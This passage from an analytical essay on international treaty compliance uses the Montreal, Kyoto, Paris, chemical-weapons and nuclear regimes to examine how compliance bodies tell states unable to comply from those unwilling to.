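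| Belarus | It was complying but wanted five more years | To ask for a timetable and consider trade restrictions |
| Ukraine | It would fall short from January 1996 and could not say for how long | To ask for a timetable and consider trade restrictions |

A technical adviser thought Bulgaria's figures for servicing refrigerators looked very high and asked why it could not do what Poland was doing. Comparing a state with a neighbour in similar circumstances is a simple way to test a claim of inability. The committee could make this comparison only because it had split up the group's joint statement. The committee's president also said there was no legal basis for the general exemption the group wanted.

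### Decision VII/18 and Russia's objections

Russia and the committee could not agree on monitoring or trade before the Meeting of the Parties in Vienna that December. The meeting adopted most of the committee's proposals anyway. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* noted that Russia had complied in 1995 and would probably not comply in 1996. It contained no formal extension of the deadline, but it accepted that the phase-out would be gradual. It also set these terms:

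- Russia would send more detail by the end of January 1996 on its political commitment, its phase-out plan and its enforcement of trade rules.
- It could export the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it made sure that nobody re-exported them to other members of the Protocol.
- It should receive international assistance and report on its progress every year. If questions arose about its reports or actions, payments should depend on settling them with the committee.

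Russia argued that the Soviet collapse was force majeure. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original Protocol, although Russia had ratified the London amendment. Werksman thinks these arguments were mainly meant to win sympathy. Russia's more practical objection was that the listed measures had to be taken in order, so members should have tried assistance and cautions before they restricted trade. It demanded a vote, but the secretariat replied that, by established practice, one objection did not prevent a consensus, and the meeting adopted the decision over Russia's dissent.

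Russia had reason to complain, because it had not yet missed the deadline when the members restricted its trade. Some of the pressure for tighter restrictions also came from developing countries that competed with Russia to sell the chemicals. The compromise wording left it unclear whether Russia could still export to developing countries. A compliance body that includes a state's commercial rivals, or answers to them, may find it hard to separate enforcement from competition.

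The evidence about Russia's willingness was mixed. Werksman stresses that Russia never rejected the Protocol's aims and could have withdrawn after giving notice. But it would then have lost much of its trade in the chemicals and some goodwill among the rich countries it depended on, so staying did little to prove it was willing to comply. Technical experts expected Russia to keep seeing a benefit in the old chemicals because it could not yet make the substitutes itself. Victor notes that Russia supplied complete baseline data only when the committee insisted on it before approving Russia's plan. Given this uncertainty, the decision used a simple form of screening, offering money on conditions that a government with no intention of changing would have found inconvenient.

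### What Russia received and what it did

In 1996 the GEF approved up to $60 million for Russia, to be paid in three instalments. That year its council made one release of funds depend on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions.

Some of the money was for closing the factories that made the chemicals. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) set out a plan to combine $8.5 million from the GEF with $19 million from other donors to compensate seven producers. They would receive 30 per cent once all of them had signed agreements, and the remaining 70 per cent only after independent checks confirmed that all the production facilities had closed permanently. A producer that took the first payment and kept operating would therefore lose the second, and could make the others lose theirs.

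The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) reports that in 1996, when Russia should have stopped, it still consumed 12,359 tonnes (weighted by damage to ozone) of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of ozone-depleting chemicals. Most production and consumption ended in 2000, more than four years late, and a little continued under exemptions for medical sprays and the aerospace industry. The GEF contributed $56.6 million and Russian companies about $24 million to the programme, which closed nearly 29,000 tonnes of annual production capacity.

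The GEF allocated almost $183 million to eighteen economies in transition, countries moving from central planning to markets. Their consumption fell from about 304,000 tonnes in 1986 to about 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007. More than nine-tenths of the reduction therefore came before 1996, largely because their economies collapsed. The World Bank reported in 1999 that Russia's consumption had fallen from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to less than 10,000 in 1998, but the first two instalments had eliminated only 2,500 tonnes of annual use by then.

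Funding probably did more to stop consumption from rising again as these economies recovered. The GEF Evaluation Office found that growth no longer brought more use of the chemicals, though it had no similar unaided countries for comparison. There is also little sign that the money helped Russia comply sooner. The committee's technical adviser had expected a delay of up to four years without financial help, and Russia took slightly longer than that with help, though his estimate may have been too optimistic. The delay was also close to the five years Russia had asked for. But because members had refused a formal extension, they could keep asking for data, and they had closures checked instead of relying on Russia's word.

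Assistance had its own problems. The grants for two aerosol manufacturers assumed a capacity of 20 million cans a year, but the companies had made 4.3 million and 6 million in 1996. Enforcement also needs funding every year, which a one-time equipment grant doesn't provide. Nobody collected data systematically after the Russian project office closed in 2004, and customs officers generally lacked the training and equipment to detect illegal imports.

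### The procedure today

States still report their own breaches. In 2025 Israel told the committee that it had consumed 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less harmful substitute for CFCs, in 2024, when its limit was 1.6 tonnes. According to the Ozone Secretariat's record, the committee asked for a plan by 31 March 2026 and invited Israel to its next meeting that July. A self-report mainly shows that a government would rather explain a breach than wait for someone to find it. It doesn't prove that the state is poor, since Israel is a rich country.

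North Korea exceeded its promised HCFC limits for 2021 by a few hundredths of a tonne, and its reports for 2023 and 2024 also showed breaches. In 2025 the committee asked it for an explanation and a revised plan. If North Korea provided neither, the committee would recommend that members consider cutting off its HCFC supplies. That year the committee also congratulated Libya on returning to compliance and banning imports of equipment containing HCFCs.

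Membership of the committee has become contentious. Two countries competed for one Eastern European seat, and the dispute held up the November 2025 Meeting of the Parties, according to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. UNEP reports that an official warned that members might need to vote for the first time in the Protocol's history, but they settled the dispute by acclamation in July 2026.

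### Kyoto's two branches

The Kyoto Protocol capped industrialised countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012 and set no caps for developing countries. Its compliance committee began work in 2006, with ten members in each branch. They served as individuals, whereas the members of the Montreal committee were states.

The Kyoto Protocol's rules assigned cases by the duty involved and the type of country, so nobody had to judge a government's motives. The enforcement branch handled only industrialised countries' emission caps, emissions accounts and eligibility to trade emission allowances. The facilitative branch could advise any member on other duties and warn an industrialised country that it was likely to miss its cap.

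Expert teams checked each industrialised country's reports and referred problems to the committee. The enforcement branch then had to apply fixed consequences:

- A country that exceeded its cap would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. It also had to submit a plan and could not sell allowances.
- A country with faulty accounts received a declaration of non-compliance and had to submit a plan to correct them.
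- A country that no longer met the conditions for emissions trading lost access to it until it did.

By the end of 2012 the branch had taken up cases against Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia, all over accounts or record-keeping rather than a missed cap. Greece, for example, lost its trading rights in April 2008 because of weaknesses in the system that produced its emissions figures, and regained them that November.

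Six of the eight states were economies in transition, a group that had received special funding under the ozone regime. Croatia's case was mainly about how to calculate its allowance, but several of the others involved administrative weakness. The enforcement branch therefore often dealt with states that looked more unable than unwilling. Its penalties seem to have worked quite well on them, because better record-keeping was affordable and several of these countries had spare allowances to sell. A penalty can help even a weak administration if the missing capacity is cheap and the government has neglected to pay for it.

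Governments made very little use of the Kyoto Protocol's facilitative branch. In 2006 South Africa, on behalf of a group of developing countries, complained that more than a dozen industrialised countries had not submitted a required progress report. The branch's members could not agree on how to proceed in most of these cases. One likely reason governments did not bring the branch their own problems is that it had no money to give them. A state that admitted failure could expect mainly advice and embarrassment, whereas under the Montreal Protocol it might get new machines.

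### Canada leaves

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. It could still have complied by buying allowances from other countries. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost at about 14 billion Canadian dollars and announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol.

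Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period covered by its emissions cap. Canada therefore never formally missed its target, and the enforcement branch never ruled on whether it had met it. The heaviest penalty would have achieved little, because it reduced a country's emissions allowance for the next period and Canada was not going to accept a cap for that period. Japan and Russia stayed in the Protocol but also refused caps after 2012.

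Canada was the clearest example of an unwilling state under Kyoto. It could have afforded to buy emission allowances, but it escaped its obligations by withdrawing with a year's notice. Leaving the Montreal Protocol would have hurt Canada more, because that treaty's members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members.

### Paris and help without penalties

Under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own emissions target. It has to prepare a national climate plan and take measures towards its target, but the treaty does not strictly require it to reach the target. The compliance committee has twelve expert members, and the treaty requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

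The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can open a case without a state's agreement only over certain procedural failures, such as a missing climate plan or mandatory report. It needs the state's consent to examine significant and persistent inconsistencies in the state's reporting, and it may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough. A state can also ask for help with its own case. In all these cases, the committee can hold a dialogue with the state, help it approach funders or recommend an action plan. For procedural failures, it can also publish a finding of fact.

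Members completed the committee's rules of procedure in 2022, and its early cases concerned missing documents. Such cases could become numerous, because about 95 per cent of members missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans, including rich countries with large environment ministries, though many submitted their plans later that year. Some governments probably lacked analysts, and others probably preferred to see what their rivals would promise. The committee had little reason to find out which governments were in which group, since it could only offer help to either.

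The Paris Agreement has no penalties, which makes it easier for governments to join, and almost every country did. Members can still leave, as the United States did in January 2026, a year after giving notice. Members may also face pressure from outside the agreement's compliance committee, since the International Court of Justice said in its 2025 opinion on climate change that the ordinary law of state responsibility still applies alongside the climate treaties.

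### Choosing between the designs

The Montreal design's main advantage is that it adds money and penalties to the kind of questioning Chayes and Chayes recommend. The committee can ask for a plan, support it with money, see what the state does and become stricter if necessary. This suits a country like Russia, which had both real difficulties and something to gain from delay. But the procedure gives members wide discretion, which they may use to be lenient with friends or hard on competitors. Kyoto's fixed rules and experts serving as individuals protected governments better against this, but they also sent countries with weak administrations to the enforcement branch.

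A design closer to Montreal's could include some of Kyoto's safeguards, such as independent experts and deadlines for decisions, without dividing the work between two branches. The Paris design is easier to defend when governments would otherwise refuse to join, or when the first priority is getting them to report at all. But it provides no way to deal with a government that reports on time and does very little.

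The Montreal Protocol's negotiators postponed the details of the non-compliance procedure until after they had agreed on the cuts. By then, countries unsure whether they could make the cuts had a reason to keep the procedure weak. Victor therefore suggests negotiating the two together, so that a government can weigh what it is promising against what will happen if it fails.

The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols had different results partly because ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to control than carbon dioxide. A few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available for most uses, and donors could pay seven Russian producers to close. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, boilers and factories in every country, so Montreal's compliance committee would have had a much harder task under Kyoto, even with the same powers.

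## Does the distinction hold in arms control, where a breach can be dangerous?

The Montreal Protocol's committee could question Russia for years because a few thousand extra tonnes of CFCs did limited damage in the meantime. Members of an arms control treaty may not have that long. A government that hides nerve gas or bomb-grade uranium could use it, or frighten its neighbours into arming, before the other members find out why it broke the rules.

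Suppose Aldova cannot account for a store of nerve gas, and the other members think there is a 10 per cent chance that its government is hiding the gas for use. Suppose also that waiting would do fifty times as much harm if Aldova is hiding the gas as pressuring it would if it is honest. If we count the harm of pressuring an honest Aldova as 1, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 from waiting and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from pressuring. Members should therefore pressure Aldova even though it is probably telling the truth, and they should do so whenever the chance that it is hiding the gas is above about 2 per cent.

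This assumes that pressure works on a guilty government and does not provoke it into using the gas or leaving the treaty. It also leaves out a third option, sending people to secure the store. Securing it reduces the danger whatever Aldova's motive, so members sometimes help a state they distrust.

### Late, but under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees compliance. States with stockpiles had ten years to destroy them and could ask for up to five more, which made 29 April 2012 the last possible date. The two largest holders both missed it, and Libya missed its own extended deadline in 2011.

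| State | Declared stock | Finished | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes | September 2017 | Lack of money in the 1990s, late start on building plants |
| United States | About 28,000 tonnes | July 2023 | Local opposition to incinerators, change of technology |
| Libya | About 25 tonnes of mustard gas | January 2014 | Equipment failure, civil war in 2011 |

Russia looked most like an unable state. It should have destroyed 1 per cent of its stock by 2000 but had no working plant. Members extended its deadlines, and foreign governments helped pay for the work. The United States alone spent about $1 billion on a plant at Shchuchye, near the Urals. Congress withheld construction money for two years, then required Russia, among other conditions, to spend at least $25 million a year of its own. As its oil revenues grew, Russia paid for most of the programme itself.

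The United States had the money, but residents near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky opposed burning the weapons, and Congress made the army look for other methods. By Tallberg's strict test of incapacity, this delay was a choice, since Congress could have overruled the residents. Even so, few governments suspected the United States of wanting to keep the weapons. It had destroyed about 90 per cent of them by 2012, with inspectors watching.

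In December 2011 the members decided that any state that missed the final date should finish as soon as possible, name a completion date and report on its progress. They imposed no penalty. Iran, whose soldiers Iraq had gassed in the 1980s, cast the only vote against. Members were probably lenient partly because the latecomers were powerful, but they treated Libya, which was not powerful, much the same way. Waiting was also fairly safe, because inspectors had counted the declared weapons and could check that they stayed where they were.

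That safety depended on the declarations being complete. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared mustard gas that he had hidden, so members had extended some of their patience to a government that was cheating. The United States, Germany and Canada helped the new government finish destroying its chemical weapons. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023), the last declared stockpile in any member state had been destroyed by July 2023.

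### Paying to remove Soviet weapons

The American money for Shchuchye came from a programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, that Congress created in 1991 at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, it left roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and about 80 in Belarus. In 1992 all three countries promised to give them up and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

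American help to Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus is one of the clearest cases of assistance working in arms control. The warheads in these countries went to Russia for dismantling, and American funds paid for safer transport and for destroying missiles and silos. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan, after its government asked for help.

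Ukraine's parliament, however, held out for compensation and security guarantees. In 1994 Ukraine received reactor fuel in return for its warheads, along with assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. These promises helped persuade Ukraine to comply, while the money for silos gave it the means. Russia broke its assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading in 2022. Any government now considering a similar bargain has reason to question the value of such assurances.

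Some members of Congress feared that paying for disarmament would free Russian money for new weapons. The programme reduced this risk by supplying equipment and contractors instead of cash, but could not remove it. In one case the United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian missile fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. Russia had not kept the fuel for weapons, but the plant was useless. Regular checks that the fuel was still there would have cost far less.

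### Syria joins under threat

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. To avoid air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under Russian and American pressure, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid bombing and was hardly a willing member, yet the other members gave it a great deal of help. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalled that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a fund for the joint mission with the United Nations. By mid-2014 the mission had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and the United States destroyed the most dangerous of them aboard a ship in the Mediterranean. The donors wanted the chemicals out of a war zone quickly, and it made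 little difference to them whether Syria could have afforded the work.

This achieved partial compliance. Assad could never use those 1,300 tonnes, but he had kept other weapons back. Flatoff (2026) recounts in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Assad's forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. A chlorine attack followed at Douma in 2018, and the United States responded both times with air strikes.

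The OPCW's own response was slower. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, sets out the steps:

1. In April 2020 the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Al-Lataminah in March 2017.
2. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any other weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things.
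3. In April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

Syria was the first member to lose its voting rights, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Unlike expulsion, this penalty left Syria bound by the treaty and open to inspection. But losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Any heavier penalty needed the United Nations Security Council, where Russia shielded Syria, as Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*.

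Treating Syria differently from Russia and the United States, which were slow to destroy weapons they had declared, is easy to defend. Syria used weapons it claimed not to have, and a lack of money or staff cannot explain dropping sarin on a town. But the judgement was slow. Members acted four years after Al-Lataminah because they waited for a careful investigation, which did not by itself protect anyone in the meantime.

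### A willing government that cannot find the weapons

Assad fell on 8 December 2024. Syria was legally the same state, so the new government inherited both the obligations and the suspension. It promised to cooperate fully. Flatoff reports that by June 2026 the government had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, an openness closer to South Africa's after it gave up its nuclear bombs than to Iraq's in the 1990s.

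Syria's new government was willing to comply but did not know where all the remaining chemical weapons were. OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) lists the obstacles: missing records, few people who remembered the secret programme, little technical expertise, money or equipment, and armed groups near the sites. The Council therefore called on members to provide equipment, training and funds. It also let Syria destroy weapons where it found them if moving or storing them would be unsafe, without waiting for the Council to approve each plan.

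In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta. Syria added them to its declaration in June, along with a production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November a team identified what it believes is more equipment from the old programme, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency.

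Nobody knows how much of Syria's chemical weapons programme remains. Assad's government declared 26 locations, and Naharnet reports that the OPCW suspects about a hundred more. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible.

Under the 2021 decision that suspended its rights, Syria could recover them only after completing every measure demanded of Assad. A government that was doing its best would still have been penalized for failing to find what its predecessor had hidden. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) changed the test by letting the Council decide on the basis of "any progress made". The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. By Abdulghany's count, 19 of the 26 questions raised about Syria's declaration were still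 unresolved at that point.

Members gave up very little leverage by acting before the work was finished, since the penalty was mild and Syria still needs foreign money and expertise. A stronger objection than lost leverage is that effort is harder to judge than results, and a future government might stage enough cooperation to recover its rights. The members seem to have worried about this, because both decisions state that they set no precedent. That restriction is unfortunate, since the reasoning would apply to any government that inherits a breach and opens its files.

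Donors have paid for inspection more readily than for Syria's own capacity. The UK government's *Statement to the 108th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* put British donations to the organisation's Syria fund at more than £1 million over a year. At a Security Council meeting on 3 September, the American delegate said the fund now covered expected costs for 2026 and 2027, then asked governments to consider supporting the Syrian authorities directly (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

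After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, and its foreign minister said the aim was to keep the weapons from radicals. The fear was reasonable, because a collapsing state may lose control of its stores within days. But the OPCW says the air strikes are among the things making it harder to find and assess what is left. Syria's delegate told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had forced inspectors to cancel visits and had at times stopped their work altogether. Inspectors may also never learn how many shells, if any, a bombed store held.

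### How a nuclear case reaches the Security Council

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards, a system of reports and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If inspectors find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. Under the agency's statute, the board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can also cut off the agency's technical aid and suspend the state's membership rights.

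The Security Council decides on heavier measures. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI agreements from arms control regimes, notes that the Council can impose sanctions or authorise military action. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving that it is building a bomb. It is enough that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. This puts the burden of proof on the state, and its reasons for failing to meet it don't matter. The rule suits a danger that needs a quick response, but it treats a government that lost its records by accident the same as one that destroyed them deliberately.

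In practice the board has considered a state's willingness to comply when choosing its response. In 1992 it reported Romania for secretly separating plutonium under Nicolae Ceaușescu, after the government that replaced him asked it to do so. In 2004 it found Libya in non-compliance but praised it for giving up its weapons programme, and reported the case to the Council for information only. The same year, South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding. South Korea had cooperated with inspectors, but it was also an American ally, and critics have doubted that the board would have treated a less friendly state so leniently.

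### What the freeze in North Korea bought

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. Inspectors soon found that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked to see two sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

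The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in 1994, after a crisis in which the United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon. North Korea froze its reactor, its plutonium plant and work on two larger reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States was to organise the supply of two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. North Korea did not have to open the disputed sites until builders had finished a large part of the first reactor.

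North Korea was poor and short of electricity, but it did not keep inspectors out because of poverty, since opening two sites would have cost almost nothing. The oil and reactors were therefore offered in exchange for stopping, and only incidentally as help with an inability to comply.

The deal broke down in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, and in 2016 and 2017 it tightened them until they covered most of the country's exports. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it had about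 50 warheads by 2025.

Defenders of the deal think it bought a valuable delay. Yongbyon produced no new plutonium for eight years, and North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. They add that the United States was late in meeting its own commitments. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors it had promised only in August 2002, and Congress repeatedly held up money for the oil.

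Critics think North Korea took the oil while it moved its bomb programme somewhere inspectors were not looking. In their view, the deal failed to secure compliance, delayed the programme little, and taught a poor dictatorship that nuclear threats bring rewards.

Both accounts fit the facts fairly well. Inspectors living nearby confirmed that the plutonium freeze was real, and the enrichment work seriously breached North Korea's promises. The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without the deal. If North Korea would otherwise have had dozens of bombs by 2000, the oil was worth its cost. If firmer pressure in 1994 would have opened the two sites, the deal was a mistake, but China opposed sanctions at the time, and a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. The deal's clearest weakness was that it delayed the inspections that would have tested North Korea's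 intentions until after the country had received most of a reactor.

The sanctions have a poor record too. They came after the first test, when North Korea had already made most of the sacrifices needed to become a nuclear power, and they did not prevent five more tests. They became harder to police after Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the expert panel that monitored them.

### Iran and the deal of 2015

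An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council began imposing sanctions that December. Iran kept installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and went from a few hundred at the end of 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013.

In the 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed to run about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent (a bomb needs about 90 per cent) and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. Inspectors gained much wider access. The other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

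The negotiators also ensured that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to stop UN sanctions on Iran from returning. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, even though IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration argued that it did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough and left out missiles and Iran's part in regional conflicts. Iran complied for another year, then exceeded the limits one after another, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

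Supporters of the deal conclude that sanctions relief kept Iran in compliance for as long as Iran received it. Opponents reply that Iran was only waiting for the main limits to expire, some after ten years and others after fifteen. Nobody can now test that, because the United States withdrew in the deal's third year. The evidence from before the withdrawal better fits the supporters' view. Reimposing sanctions on a state that is complying also removes their value as an incentive, because the state is penalized whether or not it complies.

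Sanctions still deserve some of the credit for the 2015 nuclear deal, since Iran was under heavy sanctions when it negotiated and wanted them lifted. They seem to have worked as something to trade, but for nine years they failed to stop Iran's centrifuges on their own.

### Iran's plea of impossibility

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance again, this time because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. At the time, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors no longer knew where the material was.

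In August, Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day process. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed with the IAEA on a framework for new inspections, but the three governments considered it insufficient. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September, although Russia and China denied that the move was legal.

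The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. That June the IAEA board demanded access and an account of the uranium but, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), did not report Iran to the Security Council. It did so on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), little is likely to follow, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any new measure. The Council also has less left to threaten, because the old sanctions are already back in place.

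Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". This wording is close to that of the force majeure rule, and the claim has some merit, since inspectors cannot safely enter collapsed tunnels and Iran did not bomb the sites. Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, reported that Tehran blamed the standoff entirely on the United States and Israel.

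But other facts suggest that Iran is choosing not to comply. Arms Control Today reports that Iran has also refused to send updated reports on its nuclear material. These might be incomplete if the uranium is under rubble, but Iran could still report what it knows. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If Iran can offer access in exchange for an agreement, it can allow at least some access now.

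Iran also has a motive that fits neither category well. A government that expects more air strikes may fear that if it discloses where its uranium is, those sites will be bombed. That fear could deter even a government with no plan to build a bomb, though one with such a plan could also use it as an excuse. Outside help in clearing the sites, and a pledge from Israel and the United States not to bomb them while inspectors were there, would remove the genuine obstacles behind Iran's plea.

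## What counts as evidence that a state is unwilling?

When Iran said in 2026 that access to its bombed sites was "materially impossible," it mixed a real obstacle with a refusal. Many claims of inability are similarly hard to judge, because "unable" can describe several different conditions, and a government may face one while exaggerating another.

### What "unable" can mean

Aldova, the invented state with no laboratory and too few inspectors, lacks resources. Other members can check such a shortage against budgets, staff lists and prices, but these records don't show whether the government could have avoided it by spending its money differently.

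A government may also have money but lack control over the firms or territory that its obligation covers. It can usually pass a law, and Chayes and Chayes think it is perhaps fair to hold a government to account if it fails to do even that. Making companies obey the law is harder, even for rich states.

A state may be unable to control part of its territory. In 2005 the International Court of Justice considered whether Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Zaire's eastern border region in the 1990s. The court found that neither Zaire nor Uganda had been able to stop the rebel groups there, and that Zaire's inaction did not amount to toleration. Uganda's failure was useful evidence of Zaire's inability, because Uganda had a strong reason to stop the attacks.

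A lack of support at home is harder to classify. Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. A deal must fall within the leader's "win-set", the agreements that enough people at home would approve. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise because doing so is advantageous, from involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise but cannot get it approved. In trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change.

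Leaders have mixed reasons for admitting that they face domestic constraints. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, American officials worked hard to convince other governments that President Carter faced severe domestic limits on energy policy, but they also had to convince them that he could deliver what he did promise. Looking constrained helps a leader to promise less, but other governments won't value the promises of a leader who looks too constrained to keep them.

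Whether a hostile parliament makes a state unable depends partly on what ability is. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes that people are able to do whatever they would tend to succeed at if they tried and did not give up. He imagines Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill has no illness or compulsion, but he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that this frees him from the duty to stop. Bill cannot muster the will, but he could dispose of his rubbish properly if he tried. If everybody were like Bill, each person would have the same bad excuse.

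Estlund writes about people and theories of justice, but his test also works for treaties. Suppose Berent's president sincerely proposes a ban on the solvent and parliament votes it down. The president has tried and failed, and so is unable. But parliament could pass the ban if its members chose to, and the obligation belongs to Berent as a whole, so Berent is unwilling even though its president is not. By this standard, Tallberg was too generous in counting a slow parliament as a limit on capacity, unless the parliament was trying to pass the law and had too much to do.

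The president's difficulty still matters. Estlund grants that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave, so negotiators need a treaty that Berent's parliament might pass. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that some requirements are too demanding to bind anyone. A government that would face a coup if it complied might have a case on those grounds, but it would have to argue that the burden was unreasonable, not just that its supporters disliked it.

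### Why a plea of inability proves so little

A water sample taken below a factory can show pollution, but not whether the state was unwilling or unable to prevent it. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) explains that treaties need monitoring because each member knows more about its own compliance than the others do. Drawing on earlier work, it distinguishes between what negotiators need to know, which is what other governments want, and what members need to know once a treaty is in force, which is what the others are doing. Monitoring systems mostly collect information about what members are doing. But a compliance body choosing between a grant and a penalty needs to know what the government wants, at a stage when few people are collecting that information.

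Dai also points out that the victims of a breach can monitor compliance at little expense. Fishermen downstream of Aldova may notice dead fish before any inspector arrives, but they probably won't know whether the ministry upstream lacks money or lacks interest in complying.

Evidence helps show whether a state is unwilling or unable to comply only to the extent that one kind of state is more likely to produce it than the other. If the compliance body asks a government why it missed a deadline, the answer may be weak evidence, because both kinds of state have reason to plead inability. Suppose that half the states that miss a deadline are unable and half are unwilling, and that 95 per cent of the unable states and 90 per cent of the unwilling ones plead inability. The chance that a state making the plea is really unable is then 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent, compared with 50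 per cent before the plea.

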